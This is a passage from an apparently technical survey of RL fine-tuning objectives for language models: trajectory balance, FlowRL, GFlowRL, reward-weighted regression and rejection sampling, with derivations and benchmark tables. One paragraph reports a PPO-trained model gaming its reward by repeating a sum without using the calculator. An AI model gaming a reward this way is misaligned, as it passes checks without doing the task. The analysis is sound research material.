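where π_θ(s′ | s) is the probability of the tokens that lead from s to s′. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Trajectory balance is the special case that runs from the empty prefix to the finished response.

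The same condition was already known in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward plus β times the policy's entropy. There, the value of a prefix is V(s) = β log F(s) when R = exp(r/β). Substituting gives

V(s) = V(s′) − β log π_θ(s′ | s)

This objective is path consistency, a training objective introduced in 2017, written for the case where the reward arrives only at the end. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are equivalent for text and that others had already used path consistency to generate text.

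One version of GFlowNet fine-tuning avoids learning F or Z by letting a response stop after any token. At the optimum, the flow into the stop symbol after s, F(s)·π_θ(stop | s), must equal the reward for ending there, R(s), so R(s)/π_θ(stop | s) can replace F(s). The loss sums a squared error over every pair of positions, or 210 terms for a 20-token response.

This shortcut needs an informative reward for every prefix. A language model's likelihood provides one, but a verifier that checks only finished solutions doesn't, because it gives nearly every unfinished solution a score of zero.

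### The first large demonstration

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 6 billion parameters this way. In most of their tasks, the model had to fill in missing text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer. The reward R was the joint probability a language model assigned to the question, reasoning and answer. The target distribution was therefore the posterior over the reasoning, given the question and answer.

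Each training batch combined samples from the policy, samples from a tempered policy, and past responses from a replay buffer. The buffer kept only the responses with the highest rewards.

In the random-integer test from the first section, GFlowNet training removed the skew that PPO left, but the reward directly specified the uniform target. The test shows that the two objectives differ, though it is not evidence that GFlowNets find diverse answers when nobody has specified the right proportions. Hu and colleagues also note that supervised training on uniform samples would have worked.

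The next task was to continue a text with a likely sentence. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't reliably produce one, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60 percent of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and writes the complete sentence "No." the other 40 percent. At very low temperature, it starts with "The" and produces a sentence that originally had only a 6 percent probability. Hu and colleagues instead set R to the probability of the whole sentence raised to a power above 1. With eight samples per prompt, the trained model found sentences with higher likelihood than diverse beam search, a search method that penalizes similar candidates. With five times as many candidates, the search matched the model's likelihood, but its sentences were much less varied.

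In the infilling task, the model wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the stories at 3.4 out of 5 after GFlowNet fine-tuning, 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 with prompting alone. Stories with their original fourth sentence scored 4.3. Neither the continuation test nor the infilling test included a model trained to maximize reward, so the results don't show whether sampling in proportion to reward was better than maximizing it.

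In the classification task, the model wrote a reason of at most five tokens, then decided whether a sentence from a movie review was objective or subjective. The table shows accuracy in percent for different numbers of labeled examples. The replay buffer started empty in the last row. In the other GFlowNet runs, it started with reasons that Hu and colleagues got by prompting the original model.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
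|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the examples | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet with an empty buffer | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

GFlowNet fine-tuning did best with few labels. The paper's main reported gain of 10.9 points with ten labels came from GFlowNet training followed by a supervised step, while GFlowNet training alone gained 7.1 points. With an empty buffer, it did no better than supervised training with 10 or 20 labels and much worse with 50.

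In the arithmetic task, the model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that could only handle two at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with three or four numbers, so problems with five numbers tested generalization. Hu and colleagues also put up to 50 worked solutions into the buffer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
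| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 stored solutions | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 10 stored solutions | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, no stored solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Without the stored solutions, GFlowNet training loses its large advantage over PPO and does slightly worse. This is good evidence that learning off-policy from a few good examples helps. Because PPO had no comparable way to learn from stored solutions, the comparison is weak evidence that sampling in proportion to reward helps.

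Hu and colleagues instead argue that GFlowNet training avoided the useless, high-reward strings that PPO had learned to produce because it matches the whole distribution rather than settling on one mode. Their published samples contradict this. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO's model repeated the sum without calling the calculator, and this string had a log-reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the GFlowNet model's correct solution. A model that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would produce the useless string about 11,000 times as often as the correct solution. The GFlowNet model succeeded on this problem because it had not matched its target, and the stored solutions probably kept it close to correct ones.

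### FlowRL

Zhu and colleagues released FlowRL in September 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It applies trajectory balance to mathematical and coding problems with solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. Its loss for a response of n tokens is

w·(log Z_φ(x) + (1/n)·log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − η·r̂(x, y))²

A small neural network computes log Z_φ(x) from the policy's internal representation of the prompt. FlowRL normalizes the reward r̂ within each group of responses, as GRPO does. The importance weight w compares the current policy with the slightly older one that generated the response. FlowRL clips this weight to keep it close to 1 and doesn't differentiate through it.

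Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by n because they found that gradients exploded on long responses. This steadies training but changes the target. Setting the loss to zero now gives

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(n·(η·r̂ − log Z_φ))

As with DMPO, the length n now multiplies the reward. With η = 15 and two 1,000-token responses, a gap of 0.1 in normalized reward multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by exp(1,500), compared with the reference model. The target also favors longer correct responses. If a correct 1,000-token response becomes three times as likely as under the reference model, an equally correct 2,000-token response becomes nine times as likely.

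The on-policy gradient leads to a similar conclusion. If all responses have length n, log Z_φ drops out as before, and FlowRL's average gradient matches that of penalized reward maximization with β = 1/(η·n). For 1,000-token responses, β is about 0.00007, far below the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. If lengths vary, log Z_φ no longer drops out, and a positive log Z_φ pushes the policy toward longer responses.

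Zhu and colleagues' analysis of their method, FlowRL, shows that its objective is expected reward plus entropy plus the log-probability under the reference model. This is KL-regularized reward maximization, although they present FlowRL as a fundamental shift from maximizing rewards to matching their distribution. In their tests, FlowRL had higher average accuracy and more varied solutions than GRPO and PPO, but its loss differs from the GRPO and PPO losses in so many ways that the gain can't be attributed to a broader target.

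The importance weight is also surprising because trajectory balance is supposed to work without one. Zhu and colleagues say that the loss assumes on-policy samples. It does need them to be equivalent to reverse KL, but its optimum doesn't depend on them. Still, removing the weight cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on math problems from 35.6 to 26.7 percent. Clipping keeps the weight close to 1, so this is a large drop, and the theory of the exact optimum doesn't explain it.

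### Close relatives

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, arrive at nearly the same loss from KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They sample several responses to a prompt and minimize

(1/2β)·(β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y) + B)²

where B is the average of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the other responses in the group. Multiplying the trajectory balance residual by β gives the same expression with β log Z_φ in place of B. At the target, r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response, so B is then exactly right. The method is therefore trajectory balance with a constant estimated from each group instead of a learned one. Do and colleagues prove that its on-policy gradient is the gradient of the penalized objective J with the sign reversed, and they trace related methods to path consistency.

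The squared loss used to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model Moonshot AI released in 2025, belongs to the same family. According to Zhu and colleagues, Kimi's developers approximate β log Z, where Z is the normalizing constant, with the average reward of the sampled responses. The two values can be far apart. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.384 for samples from the reference model, while β log Z is 0.889.

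A wrong estimate of the normalizing constant does no harm on average in on-policy training, because any constant drops out of the expected gradient. In off-policy training, it shifts the optimum. The residuals cannot all be zero, and the loss is lowest when each residual is proportional to π_θ(y)/μ(y), where μ is the distribution of the samples in the buffer. The trained policy therefore depends on what the buffer contains. Importance weights remove this dependence by reweighting the stored samples to match the current policy, but they bring back the noise that trajectory balance was supposed to avoid.

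Do and colleagues accept this tradeoff. Their best-performing off-policy version uses the average reward as its constant and weights each response by π_θ(y)/μ(y). They observe that these weights tend to shrink as responses get longer, which favors concise solutions.

Being able to learn from old samples is most useful when generating responses takes longer than training on them. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy while others update it, so neither group has to wait. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025), uses the trajectory balance loss to separate exploration from learning in this way. *Flow of Reasoning*, by Yu and colleagues (2025), uses GFlowNet training to learn varied ways of reasoning from very few examples. According to Zhu and colleagues, both papers include the reference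 model in R, so the target distribution is anchored to that model instead of being proportional to the reward alone.

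## What does reward-weighted regression do differently?

Reward-weighted regression turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning. The trainer samples responses, scores them, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β). If the samples come from the reference model, this minimizes the forward KL from the anchored target. The weights don't depend on the policy, so the trainer can compute them before training starts. If the trainer instead repeats the process with samples from the latest model, the target becomes sharper every round.

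### From weighted imitation to forward KL

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of a set of examples. The weighted version minimizes

L(θ) = −E[w(x, y)·log π_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from π_ref and w = exp(r/β)/Z(x)

The loss L equals the forward KL from the target p to the policy π_θ, up to a constant. The KL's only policy-dependent term is −Σ p log π_θ, which equals L because p = π_ref·w.

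In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, A and B each have a weight of 3.02, C has 0.41 and D has 0.0001. A distributional policy gradient would use the same weights if it never updated its proposal.

The distribution that weighted regression fits depends on where the samples come from as well as on the weights. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that weighted supervised training fits the distribution proportional to the probability under the sampler, q, times the weight. Suppose the responses come from the drifted policy of earlier sections, which answers A 90 percent of the time and B 1 percent. With the same exp(r/β) weights, the fitted distribution gives B 1.1 percent instead of the 6.0 percent in the anchored target. Multiplying each weight by π_ref/q restores the anchored target.

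### From robot arms to language models

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used the method to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path. Their algorithm, based on expectation–maximization, alternates between giving each sampled action a share of the total weight based on its transformed reward and fitting the policy to the weighted actions. For their simple policies, the fitting step is ordinary weighted linear regression. During training, they set the temperature to the weighted average cost of the sampled actions, so the weight became more concentrated on high-reward actions as the arm improved. In a one-dimensional test, this adjustment made learning four times faster.

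Peters and Schaal assumed that transforming the reward would leave the best policy unchanged. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that the transformation can change the best policy when rewards are noisy. Suppose one answer always scores 0.5, while another scores 0 or 0.9 with equal chance, for an average of 0.45. At β = 0.1, the weight exp(r/β) averages 148 for the first answer and 4,052 for the second, so training favors the worse answer by a factor of 27. KL-regularized reward maximization and trajectory balance avoid this problem because they average r instead of exp(r/β). The problem also doesn't arise with a verifier that always gives the same response the same score.

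*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reward in the exponent with the advantage, which is the reward minus its expected value in that situation. For a language model, subtracting a baseline b(x) multiplies all the weights for a prompt x by the same factor. This changes how much the prompt counts in training but leaves its target unchanged.

Without a baseline, easy prompts count more than hard ones, as they do in a distributional policy gradient that leaves out Z(x). Using the average reward as the baseline can make hard prompts count more. For example, with this baseline and β = 0.1, a problem the reference model solves 1 percent of the time counts 2.7 times as much as one it solves half the time. Shu and colleagues note that a baseline of β log Z(x) makes all prompts count equally.

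Peng and colleagues also reuse old data by keeping a buffer of samples from many past policies. They fit each new policy to the mixture of those policies, multiplied by the exponentiated advantage. This slows the drift that repetition causes but doesn't stop it, because samples from newer policies gradually replace older ones in the buffer. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, since a single very large weight can make the gradients explode.

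### Rejection sampling is the 0-or-1 case

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps only the correct responses and imitates them equally, so correct responses have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. When the samples come from the reference model, the target is the filtered reference model, which produces 93.75 percent A and 6.25 percent B. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that a distributional policy gradient reduces to this method when it uses a fixed set of samples from the base model.

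In each round, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples several responses per prompt from the current model, keeps those with the highest reward, and fine-tunes on them. STaR, a related earlier method, generates one response per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*). It retrains from the original model in every round, and for difficult problems it puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.

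*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* interprets both methods as approximately minimizing the forward KL from some high-reward target, which is not always the filtered reference model. If each answer in the example were a single token, greedy decoding would always give D, and all of STaR's training data would have to come from the hint.

Small choices about which correct responses to keep also change the target. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), the rejection-sampling runs draw eight responses per prompt and keep only the shortest correct one. In the four-answer example, this rule gives B a share of 1.3 percent if A is shorter and 15.6 percent if B is shorter, compared with 6.25 percent under the filtered target.

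### What repetition does

If every round samples from the latest policy and fits its weighted target exactly, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

This is the anchored target at a temperature of β/k. The table shows the example with β = 1 in every round, in percent.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
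| 1 | 49.5 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 84.9 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 93.3 | 6.2 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Limit | 93.75 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

Ten rounds at β = 1 give the same distribution as one round at β = 0.1. C gains probability in the first two rounds because it scores better than most of the policy's answers, then loses it once A dominates.

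Repeating the regression therefore moves the policy toward reward maximization. In the limit, the policy produces only the top-scoring responses, in the same proportions relative to one another as under the reference model. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the highest reward when the weights are linear in the reward and the policy can fit its target exactly.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for image generators retrained on pictures that people pick from sets of K alternatives. The chance of picking each picture is proportional to the exponential of its reward. When K is large, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to KL-regularized reward maximization at β = 1/t. A picture's probability can grow at most K-fold per round, so a small K slows the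 shift toward high-reward pictures.

Ferbach and colleagues warn that this process loses diversity, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes the outcome as mode collapse. For an exact fit, the proof shows only that differences in reward disappear, while all the variety among equally good outputs survives. But exact ties are rare when rewards are real-valued, so the warning is justified.

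With 0-or-1 weights, an exact update removes every wrong answer in the first round, so the policy reaches the limit immediately and further rounds don't sharpen it. Any later loss of variety among correct answers must come from finite samples, an imperfect fit or a selection rule like the preference for short responses.

### Keeping the target fixed

The simplest way to avoid the drift is to keep training on the original reference samples. This holds the target at π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z throughout, but the model never trains on better responses than the reference model produced.

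Another option is to sample from the latest policy π_k and multiply each weight by π_ref/π_k. In the drifted example, this factor is 2 for B and one third for A. The method can then find new responses without changing the target, although the correction becomes very noisy for long responses.

A trainer can also plan for the drift. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 give a final temperature of 0.1, and the weights in each round are much more even than in a single round at 0.1.

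Mixing reference samples into every round limits the drift but leads to a different target. If half of each round's training data comes from the reference model and half from the weighted samples, then at β = 0.1 the policy settles at 61 percent A, 4 percent B, 5 percent C and 30 percent D. D cannot fall below half its original probability, however low its reward.

### Effective sample size

When a few responses have most of the weight, a large dataset can contain little usable information. The effective sample size measures this, and for weights that average 1, it is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. In the example, 100 weighted samples are roughly as informative as 81 samples drawn directly from the target at temperature β = 1, and as 34 at β = 0.1.

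For the filtered target, the effective sample size is the number of correct responses. If the reference model is right 1 percent of the time, 1,000 samples give an effective sample size of about 10. Shu and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature can't avoid this, because any anchored target that is nearly always correct must concentrate on those few responses.

A small sample may contain no correct response. At a 1 percent success rate, eight samples per prompt will miss for 92 percent of prompts, and a 95 percent chance of at least one success requires 299 samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about RAFT and criticizes standard implementations as too coarse. Training longer on the same samples doesn't help, because they still contain no correct response.

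The measured effective sample size can hide this failure. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, their weights are equal and the measured value is 100 percent. With weights normalized to average 1 for each prompt, the model then trains on eight wrong responses at full weight. Leaving out such prompts avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from its hardest problems.

Shu and colleagues prove that fresh samples from improved policies find good responses more often than the same number of reference samples. If the reference model succeeds 1 percent of the time and β = 1, five exact rounds of eight samples would find at least one correct response 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for 40 reference samples. But an exact round raises the probability of correct responses even if none of the eight samples was correct. In practice, a model with no correct samples for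 a problem would have to improve by generalizing from other problems, so the real advantage could be much smaller.

The training objective is also a poor measure of missing variety. Shu and colleagues show that a policy restricted to the stored responses must fall short of the optimum of J by at least β log(1/p(S)), where p(S) is the total probability of those responses under the target. If the stored data contain no B, this minimum shortfall is only 0.006 at β = 0.1.

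### No direct penalty for bad responses

All the weights are zero or positive, so no term in the loss directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Its probability falls only because probabilities sum to 1. This is enough in the idealized policy with one logit per answer, because raising the probabilities of A and B lowers the probability of D.

A language model makes many choices in sequence, so the effect is less reliable. Training on a correct solution lowers the probability of other tokens at each point along that solution. If the model still takes a wrong first step, this training can help it recover only through generalization. If a wrong solution differs from a correct one only in its last line, training on the correct one also makes most of the wrong one more likely.

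A policy gradient with a baseline can learn directly from wrong responses, but the baseline only reduces noise and doesn't change the average update. A single small RAFT update therefore has the same average direction for a prompt as a policy gradient on correctness.

Importance weights can bring supervised training closer to the policy gradient. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, observe that imitating correct responses raises a lower bound on the expected reward. One way to see this uses the inequality t ≥ 1 + log t. With b equal to 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest,

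E[b(y)] under π_θ = E[b(y)·π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] under π_ref ≥ E[b(y)·(1 + log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)))] under π_ref

The two sides are equal at the start of training, but the bound loosens as the policy changes. For the filtered target in the example, the bound is 0.68, while the true accuracy is 1. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each response's weight by π_θ/π_ref. With exact weights, the gradient becomes the policy gradient on correctness, so the correction moves training toward maximization. The factor π_ref/π_k discussed above is instead meant to keep the anchored target in place.

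Their method scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, but *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 17.6 percent for the same method in its own experiments. Results from different setups are therefore weak evidence about the loss function itself.

### Comparisons with policy gradients

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with policy gradients on math problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's clipped ratio between new and old token probabilities. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three benchmarks with 16 responses per problem.

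| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its entropy fell much more quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the entropy more stable and improved RAFT++ late in training.

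Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples help maintain exploration. However, they found that dropping prompts with only wrong responses greatly improved the plain policy gradient, so negative samples are not always useful. Part of RAFT++'s loss of entropy may instead come from prompts that the model already solves. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO makes no reward-driven update, while RAFT++ keeps reinforcing them. A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets all four right 66 percent of the time, so chance imbalances have many opportunities to build up.

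*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found a much larger gap between the two approaches. It trained models with each method on the same sets of problems and also measured pass@k. The table gives results in percent for one training set, along with two control runs. The pass@k columns cover 100 test problems.

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on harder problems | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
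| None | 42.5 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 98.0 |
| Rejection sampling, once | 51.2 | 21.6 | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | 58.5 | 25.0 | 85.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 34.8 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Control with a format reward | 60.3 | 26.4 | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Control with a random reward | 33.6 | 14.0 | 74.7 | 91.0 |

The choice of training problems mattered less than the method. Across three training sets, test accuracy was 51 to 54 percent with a single round of rejection sampling and 70 to 77 percent with GRPO. The format control was more accurate than even repeated rejection sampling, so much of the gain from rejection sampling could come from better formatting. Pass@64 can't be used to distinguish the methods, because the untrained model solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 tries and the trained models lost only a few.

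The number of rounds may explain why RAFT++ did so much better in the earlier study. A single round of rejection sampling can only teach the model to reproduce what it could already do. RAFT++ sampled new responses at every iteration and corrected for changes in the policy between updates, which makes it very similar to a policy gradient method.

Shu and colleagues nevertheless got good results from one round of sampling with exponential weights. On the MATH benchmark, their method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 55.8 to 62.0 percent in 14 hours, while GRPO reached 61.4 percent in 56 hours. They describe this as a saving in optimization time, so it may leave out the time spent generating the responses beforehand. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.6-point difference in accuracy is inconclusive.

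In the same experiment, training with weights equal to the raw reward reached 58.4 percent. Shu and colleagues attribute the 3.6-point gap to the different target. But with a 0-or-1 reward, raw weights give the filtered target, which is nearly identical to the exponential one at low β. The two methods also weight prompts differently. Raw weights count a problem with seven correct responses out of eight seven times as much as a problem with one, while normalized exponential weights count them equally. Normalizing the raw weights for each prompt would show how much of the gain came from giving hard problems more influence.

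## Why does training become unstable, and what steadies it?

Training becomes unstable when a badly estimated normalizing constant or a few extreme responses dominate the updates. Trainers steady it by estimating the constant from the current samples, capping extreme values and averaging over the length of a response. These remedies work, but some also change the distribution the model learns.

### The learned partition function

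FlowRL, the GFlowNet method for long mathematical solutions, trains a small network to estimate log Z for each prompt. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of FlowRL's instability to this network. They compared FlowRL's gradient norms, which measure the overall size of a gradient, with those of their own replacement method, GFlowRL, over 421 training steps. They took the FlowRL figures from logs that its developers had published.

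| Gradient norm | FlowRL | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 158 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Median | 1,140 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 3.2 × 10^14 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Steps above one million | 55 | 0 | 0 |

FlowRL's explosions began at step 106 and affected 13 percent of all steps.

Gradient clipping can keep an exploding gradient from moving the model far. Liu and colleagues list a clipping threshold of 1 for all three methods, so the trainer shrinks any larger gradient to a norm of 1. If the published FlowRL run used the same threshold, each explosion probably wasted a step without ruining the model. That would explain how FlowRL could lose so many steps and still score higher than GRPO.

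Liu and colleagues tested whether the network was useful by replacing its output with random noise. At each step they drew log Z from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the values FlowRL's network had produced. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 36.2 percent with the noise and 35.6 percent with the network.

The on-policy gradient explains why. Any constant in the residual drops out of the average gradient, and so does a random number that doesn't depend on the response. It makes the updates less steady without changing their average. (Dividing by length, as FlowRL does, makes this only approximately true when lengths differ.)

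The noise was also small compared with the reward term. FlowRL rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies them by 15, so the reward term varies about 15 times as much as the noise. The rescaled rewards average zero in every group, so the best constant is close to zero for every prompt, and the network has almost nothing left to learn. For FlowRL, this contradicts Liu and colleagues' argument that the network fails because it has to learn a complex function of the prompt within a few hundred steps.

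With a 32-billion-parameter model, however, noise lowered accuracy from 48.4 to 44.7 percent. Neither comparison is tightly controlled. On every benchmark, the FlowRL scores match those that Zhu and colleagues had published, so Liu and colleagues probably compared new runs with old ones. The test shows that a model can learn well without the network, but the network may still be useful at some scales.

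It also doesn't show where the explosions come from. With eight responses per group, the reward term can't exceed about 40, and the network's typical output is near zero. So a gradient a thousand times larger than usual must come from a rarer event, such as an extreme output from the network or a token whose probability has fallen almost to zero. The best evidence that the network is the cause is that GFlowRL, which doesn't have one, had an average gradient norm of 0.6 even without its own clipping. But GFlowRL also used a smaller η, 8 instead of 15. Recording the gradients of FlowRL with random noise would be a more direct test.

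### Estimating log Z from the batch

GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the G responses that the trainer has already sampled for the prompt:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/G) · Σ [η·r(x, y_i) + log π_ref(y_i | x) − log π_old(y_i | x)]

Here π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the responses. Each term in the sum is the value of log Z that would make that response's residual zero. The trainer treats the average as a constant when computing gradients.

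Suppose the drifted policy from the earlier sections produces a group of 14 A's, one B and one D, and we use the anchored target at β = 0.1. The group's estimate of log Z is 8.60, while the true value is 8.89. The residuals are −0.30 for each A, −2.09 for B and +6.30 for D, so training raises the probability of A and B and lowers that of D. Because the residuals sum to zero, the estimate works as a baseline, much like the average reward in GRPO.

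Before GFlowRL, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) had replaced the learned Z with a batch estimate, and the GFlowNet work on scheduling had trained on the variance of the same terms. The later *FlowBalance* (2026) also blocks gradients through its partition estimate.

Results differ on how much the estimate helps on its own. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave FlowRL a batch estimate, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster and became more accurate. Liu and colleagues report that the variance loss from the scheduling work barely improved on the untrained model, raising what seems to be accuracy from 23.0 to 25.3 percent. GFlowRL reached 40.9 percent.

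The choice between a variance loss and a fixed average can't explain that gap, because the two have the same gradient. Differentiating through the average adds a term proportional to the sum of the centered residuals, which is zero. The gap must come from GFlowRL's other components, such as clipping, importance weights and division by length.

GFlowRL's published formulas are also slightly inconsistent, because the residual divides the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) by the response's length but the estimate of log Z doesn't. If the formulas are used as written, the loss for responses of equal length could reach zero only if the policy never moved away from the reference model. This does little harm on fresh samples of similar length, where a constant drops out anyway.

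Kim and colleagues defend the learned partition function. They anchor the target to π_old instead of the original reference model and keep the 0-or-1 rewards unscaled. They prove that the best-fitting constant then satisfies

accuracy = β log Z_φ − β·KL(π_old || π_θ)

The KL term stayed below 0.004 in the reported runs, so the network's output predicts how often the model solves each problem. The method uses this prediction to choose problems that the model solves about half the time.

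This prediction works because the network learns the average reward, as PPO's extra model does, rather than the true partition function. It fits the average because the policy barely moves between updates. With β set to 0.05, the true β log Z is 0.97 for a problem that π_old solves half the time and 0.77 for one that it solves 1 percent of the time, but the fitted values are close to 0.50 and 0.01. The full method was more accurate than FlowRL with a batch estimate, but it also selects and replays problems, so the comparison doesn't show that a learned constant is steadier.

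### Larger models and noisier rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Small numerical differences can change which sub-networks a token passes through, so the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model may compute different probabilities for the same text. FlowRL failed to converge on models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, while GFlowRL trained steadily on both. On a separate task with sparse and noisy rewards, FlowRL again failed and GFlowRL succeeded.

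These failures are stronger evidence than the accuracy scores, because the two methods differed in whether they trained at all. But the 235-billion-parameter GFlowRL run lasted only 30 steps, and FlowRL's explosions on the smaller model began after more than a hundred, so the short run is little evidence of long-term stability. The 30-billion-parameter model is a better test, since Liu and colleagues list 400 steps for it on coding.

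### Response length

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can have very large residuals. If each token has become 1 percent more likely than under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 4 for a 400-token response and 40 for a 4,000-token one. Squaring the log-ratio makes the longer response's contribution a hundred times as large. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) describes the same problem in other GFlowNets, where long sequences can leave short ones with almost no influence on training.

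FlowRL and GFlowRL divide the log-ratio by the length but not the reward term. When every response has L tokens, the target is proportional to π_ref·exp(L·η·r), as derived earlier for FlowRL, so the effective temperature is 1/(L·η) instead of 1/η. With L = 4,000 and η = 15, it is 1/60,000. The probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one is then multiplied by exp(60,000), so the target is almost exactly the reference model with its wrong answers removed. FlowRL also rescales rewards, which usually makes this factor even larger.

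Liu and colleagues derive the same formula but call the result "a mild length-dependent bias" and argue that it vanishes when responses have similar lengths. They are right about the preference for longer responses, but the change of temperature remains in full even when all lengths are equal. The size of the preference depends on how much lengths vary. Suppose the reference model is correct 1 percent of the time, and half of its correct answers have 3,800 tokens and half have 4,200. Under the length-normalized target, the shorter answers become 77 times as likely and the longer ones 122 times. With lengths of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, the factors would be 6 and 194, which is no longer mild.

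GFlowRL's own experiment fits this reading. Varying η from 1 to 15 changed its average accuracy only between 36.4 and 38.2 percent. Division by length makes the filter nearly the same at every setting, whereas without it the target's advantage for correct answers would rise from a factor of 2.7 at η = 1 to 3.3 million at η = 15. Gradient clipping also makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward, so this evidence is only suggestive.

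Training never gets close to zero loss. To reach it at η = 15, the model would have to make the average token of a wrong answer about 3 million times less likely, relative to the average token of a correct one, than the reference model does. The reward term therefore dominates the residual throughout training, and the update stays close to a policy gradient with a very weak KL penalty.

To get the stated temperature, a trainer can set η to about 15/4,000, or 0.004, in the length-normalized loss. The tempered loss in *f-Trajectory Balance* instead multiplies the whole residual by β, which shrinks the log-ratio and the reward term together and leaves the target unchanged. At β = 0.005, a log-ratio of 40 contributes only 0.2.

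### Clipping outlier residuals

GFlowRL also limits how much any single response can contribute by clipping its residual under π_old, which Liu and colleagues call the flow gap, to the range from −ε_low to +ε_high. Without clipping, accuracy fell from 40.9 to 37.0 percent, the average gradient norm rose about sixfold, and the largest norm nearly tripled.

Liu and colleagues correctly point out that clipping doesn't move the optimum, where every residual is zero, but this matters little if training stays far from that point. With their default η of 8 and half of the responses correct, the flow gap is about −4 for correct responses and +4 for wrong ones when the log-ratios are small. If the clipping bounds are narrower than ±4, the clip limits ordinary responses as well as outliers.

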